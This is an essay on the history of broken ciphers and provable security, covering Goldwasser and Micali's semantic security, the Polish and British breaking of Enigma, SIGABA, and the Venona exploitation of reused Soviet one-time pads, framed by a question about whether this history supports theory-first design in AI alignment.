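# Broken ad hoc ciphers and what they show about designing without theory

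## What it means for a cipher to be secure, and how the field's standard changed

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping information private or unaltered when someone is trying to read it or tamper with it. For most of its history it was a craft. People built ciphers ad hoc, from intuition and known tricks, without stating exactly what security would mean or arguing that their designs had it. Katz and Lindell's standard textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, describes an "endless cycle of constructing schemes and watching them get broken". Then *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) defined mathematically what an encryption scheme should achieve, and proved that a new scheme achieved it, provided a certain problem in number theory is hard. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) credits that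 work with turning cryptography from an art into a science.

Many people conclude from this history that a system facing an intelligent opponent needs theory before anyone builds it, because trial and error will not make it secure. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have adopted this lesson. Whether the record of broken ciphers supports it depends a good deal on what "secure" and "theory" mean.

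### The parts of a cipher

A cipher uses a key, a piece of data that the attacker lacks, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. Modern ciphers work on bits. Their most common operation is XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. XORing with the same bits again restores the original, so the same operation can both encrypt and decrypt.

A stream cipher stretches a short key into a long pseudorandom sequence, the keystream, and XORs it with the message. A block cipher, such as the American standards DES and AES, scrambles a fixed-length block into another of the same length, and only the key can reverse this. In public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, the receiver publishes one key for encrypting and keeps a different one private for decrypting, so people who have never met can communicate secretly. RSA,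 by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the best-known example. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

These are primitives, or building blocks. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, points out that a primitive alone doesn't solve any problem a user has. Designers must combine primitives into a protocol, and a bad protocol can be insecure even if its primitives are good. The obvious way to encrypt a long file with a block cipher is to encrypt each block separately under the same key. Equal blocks of plaintext then give equal blocks of ciphertext, so even if the block cipher is good, anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell where the file repeats.

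### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

No cipher is secure against everything, so a security claim has to specify an attacker. Katz and Lindell put all such claims in one form, that no attacker with a specified power can achieve a specified break. The claim limits the attacker's power but assumes nothing about strategy, because designers who try to guess the strategy tend to guess wrong.

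Cryptographers describe an attacker's capabilities with four attack models. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only some intercepted ciphertexts. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has the plaintext of a few of them, perhaps because they open with a standard greeting. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can make the system encrypt any message. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also make it decrypt ciphertexts other than the one under attack. With public-key encryption, anyone can carry out a chosen-plaintext attack because the encryption key is public.

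In all four models the attacker knows how the cipher works. This assumption is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second rule, in Petitcolas's translation (*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023), is that the system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system." The principle is practical because armies lose machines, programmers take software apart, and replacing a key is much cheaper than replacing every machine. It does not require anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas notes elsewhere that the designer only has to treat the method as public while creating it. Publishing has a separate advantage because more people then try to break the cipher.

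### "Nobody I know can break it"

The designer of a new cipher often has only one argument for it: attempts to break it have failed. In *Schneier's Law*, Bruce Schneier replies that anyone, from beginner to expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". He objects to people offering their failure to break their own cipher as evidence for it. Charles Babbage complained in 1864 that everyone with a slight acquaintance with deciphering believed they could construct a cipher nobody else could read. A reader of Schneier's post added the case of Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised what seemed a brilliant scheme, adding a pseudorandom stream to the message. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

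One problem is that designers are poor testers of their own systems. Schneier argues in *The Security Mindset* that they are too busy making a system work to notice how somebody could make it fail. Good engineers do plan for failure, but mostly for failures caused by storms and worn parts, not by an attacker looking for the weakest point.

Outside testers are of limited help. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on using his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and they broke the second version in two days, then broke the third. The fourth version survived the 40 hours in the contract, which satisfied the client.

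Surviving those 40 hours may be only weak evidence that a cipher is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent team finds the flaw in a weak cipher within 40 hours half the time. A sound cipher always survives, so survival doubles the odds that the cipher is sound. An amateur design that began with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being sound now has about two in a hundred. The client's position was probably worse, because he had patched the cipher against the same people who then tested it. Schneier thought the client was worse off than at the start, because he now owned an algorithm that was not obviously flawed and had a written report to show to buyers.

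Yet Schneier writes that most good systems got good through a cycle of design, break and repair. His example is IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic that a committee designed in public while outsiders attacked each draft. DES had received hundreds of thousands of hours of analysis. The cycle needs many skilled attackers and a lot of time, and few designs get either. The Open Smart Grid Protocol, a standard for equipment on the electricity grid, evidently got neither. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an analysis of the protocol's home-made message authentication code, the keyed tag that lets a receiver detect altered messages. The analysts recovered the key with 13 queries, or with four queries and about 2^25 simple operations, which is trivial work for a laptop. The protocol derived its encryption key from that same key, so the attack also broke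 the encryption.

### From mental poker to a definition

The 1982 change grew out of one round of this cycle. Robert Floyd had asked whether two people could play fair poker over the telephone, and Shamir, Rivest and Adleman answered with a protocol in which the players encrypt the cards. Lipton (2010), in *breaking provably secure systems*, recalls finding a way for the dealer to control who got the aces. Rivest sent a fix by return mail. It stopped that attack, but the other player could still learn a few bits about the dealer's hand, which is enough to win money in the long run.

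The protocol represented cards as numbers and encrypted them by raising them to a secret odd power modulo a prime (keeping only the remainder after division by the prime). Raising a number to an odd power doesn't change whether it is a square modulo the prime, and anyone can test that quickly. Each encrypted card therefore leaked whether its original number was a square.

Goldwasser and Micali saw a general fault in the public-key schemes of the time. The schemes were meant to prevent anyone from recovering the whole input from the output, but this did not rule out recovering part of it. They compared this to covering your face with a handkerchief. Your mother will still recognize you, and strangers can still see your height and hair color.

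Plain RSA shows the fault clearly. Without the random padding that practical systems add, it encrypts a number m by computing m^s modulo n, where s and n are public. Suppose a voter sends 2 for yes and 3 for no, with toy values s = 3 and n = 33. Then yes encrypts to 8 and no to 27. An eavesdropper who sees 27 can encrypt both possible votes with the public key and find that the vote was no. Making n hundreds of digits long doesn't prevent this, because the eavesdropper never has to factor n or reverse the encryption. The same attack works on every public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way.

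A cipher is secure if nobody can feasibly compute anything about the plaintext from the ciphertext. Katz and Lindell report that their students usually give weaker definitions. One is that nobody can find the key, but a "cipher" that ignores its key and outputs the plaintext meets that definition. Another is that nobody can find the whole plaintext, but a scheme could meet that one and still expose nine tenths of it. A third is that nobody can find any single character of the plaintext, but the ciphertext of an employment contract might still show whether the salary is above $100,000.

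Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, the full version of their paper, call this semantic security. Whatever an eavesdropper can feasibly work out about a message with the ciphertext in hand, the eavesdropper could have worked out without it (the length of the message excepted). It is a feasible version of Shannon's perfect secrecy, which holds even against unlimited computing power. They also gave a test that is easier to work with, and proved that any scheme that passes it is semantically secure. In the form now usual it is a guessing game:

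1. The attacker, holding the public key, picks two messages of equal length.
2. A fair coin decides which of the two the system encrypts, and the attacker receives the ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so an attacker's success is measured by its advantage, Pr[correct guess] − 1/2. A scheme is secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows. Against plain RSA, the eavesdropper at the election has an advantage of 1/2, the largest possible.

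### The three parts of a proof

A scheme can pass this test only if its encryption is random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time, using the property that had marked the poker cards, whether a number is a square in modular arithmetic. The receiver multiplies two secret primes to get n, and publishes n along with a number y that is not a square modulo n. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x and transmits x² modulo n. To send a 1, the sender transmits y·x² modulo n, which is a non-square. The receiver can tell squares from non-squares because he knows the primes. Anyone can run a quick test that identifies half of all numbers as non-squares, but the scheme uses only numbers that pass it, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which of those are squares without the primes. An eavesdropper can no longer identify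 a vote by encrypting both possible votes and comparing, because each encryption comes out different. The ciphertext is much longer than the message, since every bit becomes a number as long as n.

The security proof has three parts. The definition is the guessing game. The assumption is that telling squares from non-squares modulo n, a problem Gauss discussed in 1801, is infeasible without knowing n's prime factors. The reduction connects the two by showing how to use any successful attacker to solve Gauss's problem.

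Suppose a program can tell encryptions of two long messages apart. If we change the first message into the second one bit at a time, some one-bit change must noticeably shift how often the program outputs "first message", because that frequency differs between the two messages. To test whether a number z is a square, we can encrypt the bits around that position in the ordinary way and put z in the position itself. The result encrypts one of the two neighboring messages if z is a square and the other if it is not, so the program's output gives a better-than-even guess about z. Multiplying z by fresh random squares gives new numbers of the same kind, so we can repeat the trial until the guess is nearly certain.

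Bellare describes a reduction as a wrapper around the attacker's program, and finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading because nobody proves the scheme secure outright. Lucks, in *Security by Contract*, compares the result to a contract in which the designer guarantees the scheme's security if the user supplies sound primitives and respects the stated constraints. The guarantee covers only the kinds of attack included in the definition of security. Goldwasser and Micali's definition considers an attacker who only eavesdrops, while later definitions cover attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Critics also question what such proofs are worth in practice.

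The definition of security mattered as much as the reduction. Rabin proved by reduction in 1979 that anyone who could decrypt even a small share of random numbers under his scheme could also factor n. But people send meaningful messages, and Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that these can be so sparse among the possible numbers that an attacker might read all of them without being able to factor n.

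A proof of this kind still relies on a form of "nobody I know can break it", because the evidence for its assumption is that people have tried to break it and failed. But they are now working on a short question in number theory, older than the cipher and open to anyone, rather than one designer's private system. Many schemes can share one assumption, so each attempt to break it tests all of them. This makes the evidence much better, though it is still the same kind of evidence. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) still teach the recipe in this form in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a course at MIT. They quote Micali's remark, "Either way, science wins", about the two possible outcomes, a secure scheme or a broken assumption.

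### Three meanings of "theory"

Someone who says that systems under attack need theory first could mean any of three things by "theory": a security proof of the kind just described, a body of known attacks that a designer can check a new cipher against, or a mathematical understanding of the design's structure and why it behaves as it does.

A cipher can withstand known attacks, or be well understood mathematically, without being proven secure. Bellare calls the design of good primitives "more an art than a science", and the case for DES rested on the attacks it had withstood, not on a reduction to a simpler problem. RSA came with a full mathematical explanation of why decryption recovers the message, but no proof that an attacker could not recover it too. Attackers can also use mathematical understanding to break a cipher. The fact about squares that revealed information about the encrypted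 poker cards had been in number theory books since the eighteenth century.

The word "first" also means different things in different cases. A designer can study the mathematics and write a security proof before anyone builds the system, but people learn about attacks by breaking systems that already exist.

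## Enigma: a huge number of keys and a structure that gave them away

Enigma was the main cipher machine of the German armed forces in the Second World War. The engineer Arthur Scherbius invented it in 1918, and the military strengthened his commercial model. Polish mathematicians broke it in the winter of 1932–33, and British and American codebreakers read much of its traffic until 1945. Nobody had written a definition of security for its designers to work toward. The Germans trusted the machine partly because it had an enormous number of keys.

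### How the machine worked

The operator typed a letter, and one of 26 lamps lit up to show its encryption. On the way from key to lamp, the current took this path:

1. It entered the plugboard, where cables swapped letters in pairs. A letter without a cable passed through unchanged.
2. It crossed three rotors, which were discs with 26 contacts on each face and irregular wiring between the faces. Each rotor replaced the letter with another.
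3. It reached the reflector, which joined the 26 contacts in 13 pairs and sent the current back through the rotors by a different route.
4. It passed through the plugboard again and lit a lamp.

Each keystroke also turned the right-hand rotor by one place, so typing the same letter twice usually lit two different lamps. The middle rotor moved about once every 26 keystrokes, and the left one about once every 676.

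Because the reflector joined contacts in pairs, the machine paired letters. If pressing X lit Q at some setting, pressing Q lit X at the same setting, so the receiver could decrypt a message by typing in the ciphertext. But the reflector also meant that no letter ever encrypted to itself, because current could not return along the wire it came in on.

### Counting the keys

Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts the possible settings. From 1941 the standard was ten plugboard cables, which allow 26!/(6! × 10! × 2^10) = 150,738,274,937,250 arrangements. Operators picked three rotors from a set of five and put them in order, which gives 60 choices, and the three rotors had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10^20 keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need some 5,000 years to try them all. Miller's own total is about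 10^23, because it includes 676 positions of the notches that made the rotors step. Miller quotes a German cryptographer who admitted that nobody could call the cipher unsolvable in theory, but who thought that with proper handling of keys it "must be regarded as virtually incapable of solution".

But the number of keys measures the work only for an attacker who tries complete keys one at a time. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, or more than two million times as many as Enigma. People solve such ciphers in newspapers with a pencil, because they can work out one letter at a time. Similarly, a lock with three dials of 100 numbers has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at its right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries.

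Enigma's plugboard supplied most of its keys. An attacker who could find the rotor setting without knowing the plugboard setting would have to check only 60 × 17,576 cases, about a million. The Poles and the British both found ways to do this.

### Rejewski and the doubled message key

Until September 1938, German operators began each day by setting their machines to a basic position from the key list. For each message, the operator chose three letters as a message key, typed them twice, and put the six resulting letters at the head of the message. He then turned the rotors to the message key and encrypted the text.

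Marian Rejewski, one of three young mathematicians the Polish Cipher Bureau had hired in 1932 to work on Enigma, saw what the repetition revealed. In *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, Rejewski (1980) uses the letters A to F for the machine's scramblings of the alphabet at the six positions. Suppose the first letter of a message key, x, encrypts to d in first place and to v in fourth. Since A works in both directions, it turns d back into x, and D then turns x into v. The eavesdropper can therefore tell that A followed by D takes d to v without knowing x.

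Rejewski gives three message openings as an example: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Their first and fourth letters give d→v, v→p and p→f. About 80 messages from one day usually complete the chain for the whole alphabet, and the result falls into closed cycles, such as

AD = (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

The cycle lengths here are 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1. They come in equal pairs because A and D each swap letters in pairs, and Rejewski proved that the product of two such permutations always has this form. The openings give two more products, BE and CF, in the same way.

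The plugboard changes which letters are in the cycles but not how long the cycles are. Let X be the product AD on a machine with no cables, and let S be the swaps that the cables make. With the cables in, the product is S X S⁻¹, so S relabels each letter on the way in and undoes the relabeling on the way out. If X contains the cycle (dvpf) and a cable joins d to m, the product contains (mvpf) instead, which also has four letters.

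The cycle lengths therefore depend only on the rotors. The three rotors in use at the time could be arranged in six orders, each with 17,576 positions, which made 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 cases. The plugboard, with the six cables then in use, had about 10^11 settings, so there were about 10^16 keys in total. The Poles built the cyclometer, two linked sets of rotors with lamps that showed the cycle lengths, and used it to catalogue all 105,456 cases. Looking up a day's pattern gave the rotor order and position, and comparing the letters inside the cycles gave the plugboard setting.

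To build the catalogue, Rejewski first had to know how the rotors were wired. His theorem narrowed A to F down to thousands of possible combinations, and he picked the right one by guessing that operators liked message keys such as jjj. That left six equations with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand rotor and everything to the left of it. He never learned whether they were solvable as they stood. In December 1932 French intelligence gave the Poles tables of German keys that included plugboard settings. This removed one unknown and let him solve for the right-hand rotor. The Germans changed the order of the rotors from time to time, which multiplied the number of keys by six but also put each rotor on the right in turn, so Rejewski could recover the wiring of all three.

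In September 1938 the Germans made the catalogue useless by having operators choose a new basic position for every message. But operators still typed the message key twice. Sometimes the first and fourth letters of the result matched, which meant a cycle of length one, and only about 40 percent of rotor positions produce such cycles. Rejewski's colleague Henryk Zygalski had these positions punched as holes in large sheets. Stacking the sheets according to a day's messages left fewer holes open, until one marked the probable setting. That December the Germans expanded the set of rotors from three to five. The SD, the Nazi party's intelligence service, had kept the old procedure, and Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, attribute Rejewski's recovery of the two new rotors to poor coordination among the German services.

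### Cribs, loops and the bombe

The Poles gave their methods and copies of the machine to Britain and France in July 1939. The German army stopped doubling the message key in May 1940. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England then relied on cribs, which were phrases they expected to find in a message, such as a title or the opening of a weather report.

The reflector prevented any letter from being enciphered as itself, which helped codebreakers place a crib, a phrase they expected in the plaintext. They slid the crib along the ciphertext and rejected every position where a letter lined up with itself. A wrong position for a 20-letter crib survives this test with probability (25/26)^20, or about 0.46, so the test eliminated more than half of the wrong positions without trying any keys. For a 50-letter crib, only about 14 percent survive.

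The next step was to look for loops. Suppose the crib pairs E with R at its third letter, R with W at its seventh, and W with E at its twelfth. The plugboard gives E an unknown partner, but there are only 26 possibilities. A codebreaker could guess one and try a rotor setting. At the third letter, the rotors turn E's partner into R's partner. At the seventh, they turn R's partner into W's, and at the twelfth they must turn W's partner back into the guessed letter. If they don't, the guess is wrong for that setting. If all 26 guesses fail, the rotor setting is wrong, whatever the plugboard connections are.

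One loop is a weak test of a rotor setting. At a wrong setting, each of the 26 guesses has about a 1 in 26 chance of coming back to itself, so on average one guess survives. With three loops through the same letter, the average falls to 26 × (1/26)³, or 1/676. About 1,560 of the roughly one million rotor settings would then remain for further checks.

Alan Turing's bombe ran this test electrically, with many sets of Enigma rotors wired together in the pattern of the crib's loops. Gordon Welchman improved it by exploiting the plugboard's two-way swaps, in which if E goes to K, then K goes to E. Each deduction about one letter now gave a second, so contradictions appeared sooner and the bombe could use cribs with fewer loops. The slow middle rotor also helped, since it moved at most once or so within a short crib. According to a comparison by George Lasry, a specialist in historical ciphers,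 which a reader posted under Schneier's *Breaking the M-209* (2022), the bombe needed no more than 15 to 20 letters of known text, while the best such attack on the M-209, an American field machine, needs at least 50.

### The machine, its operators and the spy

Erich Hüttenhain, a leading cryptanalyst of the German high command, told his Allied interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable "when used according to instruction". But operators chose predictable message keys and sent stock phrases, and these mistakes affected how much the Allies could read. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that in March 1944 Bletchley Park solved the keys for 62 percent of a large selection of air force traffic but only 30 percent of army traffic, and that tighter operator security and a lack of cribs often held the codebreakers back.

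But operators were instructed to double the message key, so even one who followed the rules perfectly gave Rejewski his cycles. The reflector, the regular stepping and a plugboard that only relabeled letters were all part of the machine's design. Cribs did depend on what people wrote, but every army sends routine messages, and a cipher should withstand an attacker who knows some of the plaintext.

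According to *Cracking the Enigma* (2022), a German named Hans-Thilo Schmidt sold the key tables to the French. No cipher protects messages whose keys the enemy holds, and this also applies to the naval keys that the Allies later captured at sea. But Schmidt's tables covered a limited period, and their lasting value was that they exposed the wiring, which Kerckhoffs's principle says a designer should assume the enemy already has. Rejewski also described a slower method that didn't need the tables. It required two days with the same or nearly the same rotor setting but different plugboards, and he expected to find such a pair within several hundred days. So Schmidt probably saved the Poles a great deal of time in exploiting a weakness that was already in the system.

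### What German reviewers found

After defeating Poland, the Germans found decrypted German messages among captured papers, which gave them good reason to suspect the machine, as Meyer recounts in *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal history for the American National Security Agency (NSA). The army asked a new security unit to investigate. Three of its members, apparently with no experience of ciphers, soon found the flaw in the doubled message key by theoretical work alone, about eight years after Rejewski. Their finding led the army to stop doubling the key in May 1940.

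Even so, the reviewers doubted that the Poles had used the flaw, because an attack would have needed a special machine or a long run on punched-card equipment. The Poles had in fact built special machines. The reviewers had the mathematics right but underestimated how much work an enemy would do.

In August 1943 an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The naval command preferred to blame radar and treason. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* finds that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. Yet in 1944 the navy gave the problem to Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, who knew nothing about Enigma, and within six months he had found an attack on it. The attack needed a crib of 25 letters according to Weierud and Zabell, or 50 according to Meyer. The navy decorated him and ordered changes to the rotors,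 but these came too late to matter. Frowein's result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the publisher's summary of Ratcliff's book that the German investigations all certified the ciphers as secure.

Findings like these seldom reached anyone who would act on them. Otto Buggisch, an army cryptanalyst, told interrogators that nobody had checked new machines mathematically before 1942, and that even afterward it was very hard to get anyone to act on a weakness. His colleague Walter Fricke said that the cryptanalysts never saw their own army's real traffic. When they warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, they were told that Germany had won all its battles with them. A rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made Enigma's stepping less regular, was ready for production in February 1943. Meyer writes that officials put off the decision because they still considered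 Enigma secure. A batch of 12,000 was nearly finished when the war ended.

Buggisch listed five faults for his interrogators. The right-hand rotor moved uniformly, the other two moved too seldom, the machine used too few rotors, operators had too few to choose from, and nobody could rewire the reflector. A 1946 American intelligence report agreed, and judged that correcting any one of these faults could easily have kept the Allies from breaking Enigma. Because this judgment came from the side that broke the machine, it is good evidence that Enigma failed by a fairly small margin.

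### SIGABA

The Americans also had a rotor machine, SIGABA, and there is no evidence that any enemy broke it during the war. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015) traces its design to a successful attack on an earlier machine. In the 1920s the US Navy asked William Friedman, the army's leading cryptologist, to test a rotor machine invented by Edward Hebern. Friedman broke it by exploiting the regular movement of its rotors, and concluded that every rotor machine of the time had this weakness.

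Friedman's remedy was a punched paper tape that controlled when the rotors moved. His assistant Frank Rowlett, who hated making the tapes, proposed letting a second set of rotors control the first. Friedman resisted for months because he believed that any machine that generated its own stepping would be predictable. Rowlett finally got a full hearing by threatening to go to the army's chief signal officer. He answered all of Friedman's questions, and by the next morning Friedman was convinced. The finished machine, SIGABA, had no reflector. Five of its rotors encrypted the message, and ten others determined which of the five moved at each keystroke.

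German army codebreakers began studying what were almost certainly SIGABA messages in March 1944 and gave up in September, calling the work unprofitable. SIGABA faced a much easier test than Enigma did, because the Americans kept it under armed guard and sent much of their tactical traffic on weaker machines, and there is no sign that the Germans ever had one to examine. After the war, according to an NSA history, American cryptographers worried that details of its design would leak or that the volume of traffic would help an attacker. Lasry (2021), in *Cracking SIGABA in less than 24 hours on a consumer PC*, has since broken it with computing power that nobody had in 1944.

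SIGABA had no security proof either, so a proof cannot explain why it did better than Enigma. But its designers knew how to break a machine with regular stepping because they had done it. Germany had people with similar skills, and one of them, Fritz Menzer, designed the Schlüsselgerät 41, which Bletchley Park could not read, as Lasry notes in *Modern Cryptanalysis of Schlüsselgerät 41*. However, it entered service only in 1944. Two machines with such different histories are limited evidence, but they suggest that designers benefit from knowing the attacks.

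The mathematical theory applied to Enigma came mostly from its attackers. Rejewski cites a French treatise on permutations from 1870, so the basic theory was available to Enigma's designers throughout. In 1936, four years after Poland hired three professional mathematicians, German signals intelligence employed almost none. When Germany did assign mathematicians to the problem, they quickly found the weakness of the doubled key. Removing the doubling did not make Enigma secure, because the reflector and the regular stepping remained, and the bombe needed only those and a crib.

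## Venona: Soviet one-time pads that were used twice

In the 1940s the Soviet intelligence services used the one-time pad, a cipher that, unlike Enigma, has a proof of security. American codebreakers still read parts of about 3,000 of their messages. "Venona" was the last of several cover names for this work, which ran from 1943 to 1980.

A one-time pad is a supply of random digits, at least as long as the messages it will encrypt. The sender and the receiver each hold a copy. The sender adds one pad digit to each digit of the message and drops any carry, so 7 plus 5 gives 2. The receiver subtracts the same pad digits to get the message back, and neither uses those digits again.

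### Why the pad is perfectly secret

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which had circulated as a classified report in 1945, defined the strongest secrecy a cipher can have. A cipher is perfectly secret if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message, that is, if Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m] for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur.

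The proof that the pad meets this definition takes four steps, for messages of n digits:

1. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one pad turns m into c, namely c − m.
2. All 10^n pads are equally likely, whatever the message, so Pr[C = c | M = m] = 1/10^n for every m.
3. Averaging over the messages, Pr[C = c] is also 1/10^n.
4. By Bayes' theorem, Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[C = c | M = m] × Pr[M = m] / Pr[C = c]. The two factors of 1/10^n cancel, which leaves Pr[M = m].

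An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power who tried every pad would only produce every possible message of that length. The cipher itself can be very simple. The textbook *Cryptography* notes that even the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is unbreakable if every letter gets its own new random shift.

Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy requires the key to be at least as uncertain as the message. He measured uncertainty by entropy, H, which is larger the more possibilities there are and the more evenly the probability is spread among them. Someone who has the ciphertext and learns the key also learns the message, so the remaining uncertainty about the message can't be greater than the uncertainty about the key. Under perfect secrecy the ciphertext removes none of the uncertainty about the message, so H(K) ≥ H(M). No design can get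 around this, so an organization that doubles its traffic has to print and deliver about twice as much pad.

The proof assumes that the pad is random, that the enemy has no copy of it, and that it encrypts only one message. Benson (1995), in a once-secret history of Venona, lists three ways to break such a system, each possible when one of these conditions fails. The codebreaker can obtain the pads, reproduce them by working out how their numbers were generated, or find pads that somebody has misused.

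### How reuse cancels the key

Suppose a clerk encrypts the message 47 by adding the pad digits 85 without carrying, which gives 22. Another clerk encrypts 19 with the same digits and gets 94. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second ciphertext from the first, digit by digit and without borrowing, gets 38. Subtracting 19 from 47 in the same way also gives 38. The key cancels because (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂ whatever k is.

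The eavesdropper doesn't yet know either message, but only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs have this difference. A correct guess at one message gives the other. Suppose the second message is likely to be 19. If it is 19, the pad digits were 85 and the first message was 47. If 47 makes sense in context, the guess was probably right. The same algebra applies to any cipher that adds a keystream to the message, and attackers later used it against the first Wi-Fi encryption.

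### Codebook and pad

Soviet clerks encrypted each message in two layers, according to an account by the codebreaker Cecil Phillips in *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996). The clerk first replaced each word or common phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. He then added digits from a page of the one-time pad to these numbers, starting at the page's upper left corner. Each page held 60 groups of five digits.

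The designers relied on the pad for security and assumed an enemy might capture the codebook. In June 1941 Finnish troops found a partly burned codebook in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo, and by the end of the year an agent in Berlin had reported that the Germans were trying to exploit a codebook they had got from the Finns. The KGB kept using the book until late 1943. That was reasonable as long as the pads were sound, because the system followed Kerckhoffs's principle and only the pad had to stay secret.

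For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic center printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of one-time pad key and bound them into separate pads. At 300 digits a page, over ten million digits of key existed in two sets. One set might go to the KGB in New York and its headquarters in Moscow, and the other to the Soviet trade mission in Washington and the trade ministry. The duplicates often had different page numbers.

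Phillips wrote that the center did this "for some unknown reason". Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA* attributes it to pressure from the German advance on Moscow, and Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, considers that only probable. The explanation is plausible because copying old digits is much quicker than generating new random ones. According to both accounts, the Soviets also deliberately spread the copies among separate users. If so, somebody at the center knew that the duplicate pages were dangerous.

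The clerks could not have known that pages were being reused. A clerk who used each page once and then moved to the next was following the rules exactly. But the requirement that a page be used only once covers every copy of it, anywhere in the world, and no single user could check that.

Some users also reused key themselves. Benson describes trade messages from early 1942 in which clerks used a page of key forward and then used it again backward for the next part of the message. About 4,000 pages show this pattern. But most of the intelligence messages that the Americans read depended on the factory's duplicates.

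### Finding the duplicates

The US Army had been collecting Soviet telegrams since 1939. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, began sorting them at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking center in Virginia. The analysts eventually distinguished five sets of users: trade officials, diplomats, the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence) and the GRU's naval counterpart. Trade messages, mostly about American war supplies, made up more than half the total.

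In October 1943 the unit put the first and last five groups of some 10,000 trade messages onto punched cards and searched for repetitions. If two messages begin with the same phrase and are enciphered with the same pad page, their ciphertexts begin the same way too. With true one-time pads, such matches should almost never occur. There are about 50 million pairs of messages among 10,000, and two random ciphertexts agree in two given five-digit groups only once in ten billion times. But the search found seven long matches, and the messages sent before and after them often matched too.

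Benson gives most of the credit to Lieutenant Richard Hallock, a specialist in ancient Near Eastern languages, but also records claims for three colleagues. Phillips thought they had been lucky in their choice of messages. The same search on traffic from a year later would have found nothing.

At the time, cryptanalysts believed they needed more than two messages under the same key to read any of them, and Hallock's first attempt, which ended in March 1944, failed. The difficulty was the codebook, which replaced words with four-digit numbers. A correct guess at one message therefore revealed only a number in the other, and nobody knew what it meant. With ordinary text, the guess would have revealed recognizable words.

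The analysts started with a habit of the trade officials, who sent long messages in parts and began each later part with the number of the previous one. That number was visible on the outside of the telegram, so the analysts could predict the first four code groups, subtract them from the ciphertext, and recover the pad digits at the top of the page. They filed the results in a punched-card index.

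On 1 May 1944 the KGB changed how its clerks told the receiver which page they had used. They began sending the page's first key group unencrypted and encrypting with the second group onward. This is harmless with true one-time pads, because the exposed group encrypts nothing, but when a page has been duplicated, the group identifies it to anyone who has the other copy. That November Genevieve Feinstein suggested that the opening group might be unencrypted key and proposed looking it up in the index of trade pages. Within days the unit had matched several hundred pages.

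### Rebuilding the codebook

Removing the pad left strings of code numbers, each standing for the same word or phrase wherever it appeared. The linguist Meredith Gardner slowly worked out their meanings from context and repetition, without seeing this edition of the codebook. According to Benson, by early 1947 the analysts had identified 2,600 of the KGB code's 9,999 possible groups but knew the meanings of only 320.

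NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) dates the first phrase Gardner extracted to July 1946, from a message almost two years old, while *Cryptologic Almanac* says he read a message in February of that year. In December 1946 he read a list of scientists working on the atomic bomb. From 1947 to 1952, the analysts broke most of the solvable KGB traffic between the United States and Moscow, which helped the FBI identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy in 1949. The messages from 1942 and 1943 used the older codebook, and the analysts could not break them until Samuel Chew broke into that system in 1953. The Americans realized only then that they had owned a copy of the burned Petsamo codebook since 1945.

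NSA gives the share of messages that the analysts could read, at least in part:

| Sender and route | Year | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow | 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval GRU, Washington and Moscow, both directions | 1943 | about 50% |

The analysts read no naval GRU messages on that route from any other year. For the KGB in New York, 1.8 percent is 23 messages out of nearly 1,300. NSA attributes the rise after 1942 mainly to the number of duplicate pages in use, so the table largely reflects where the Soviets used those pages.

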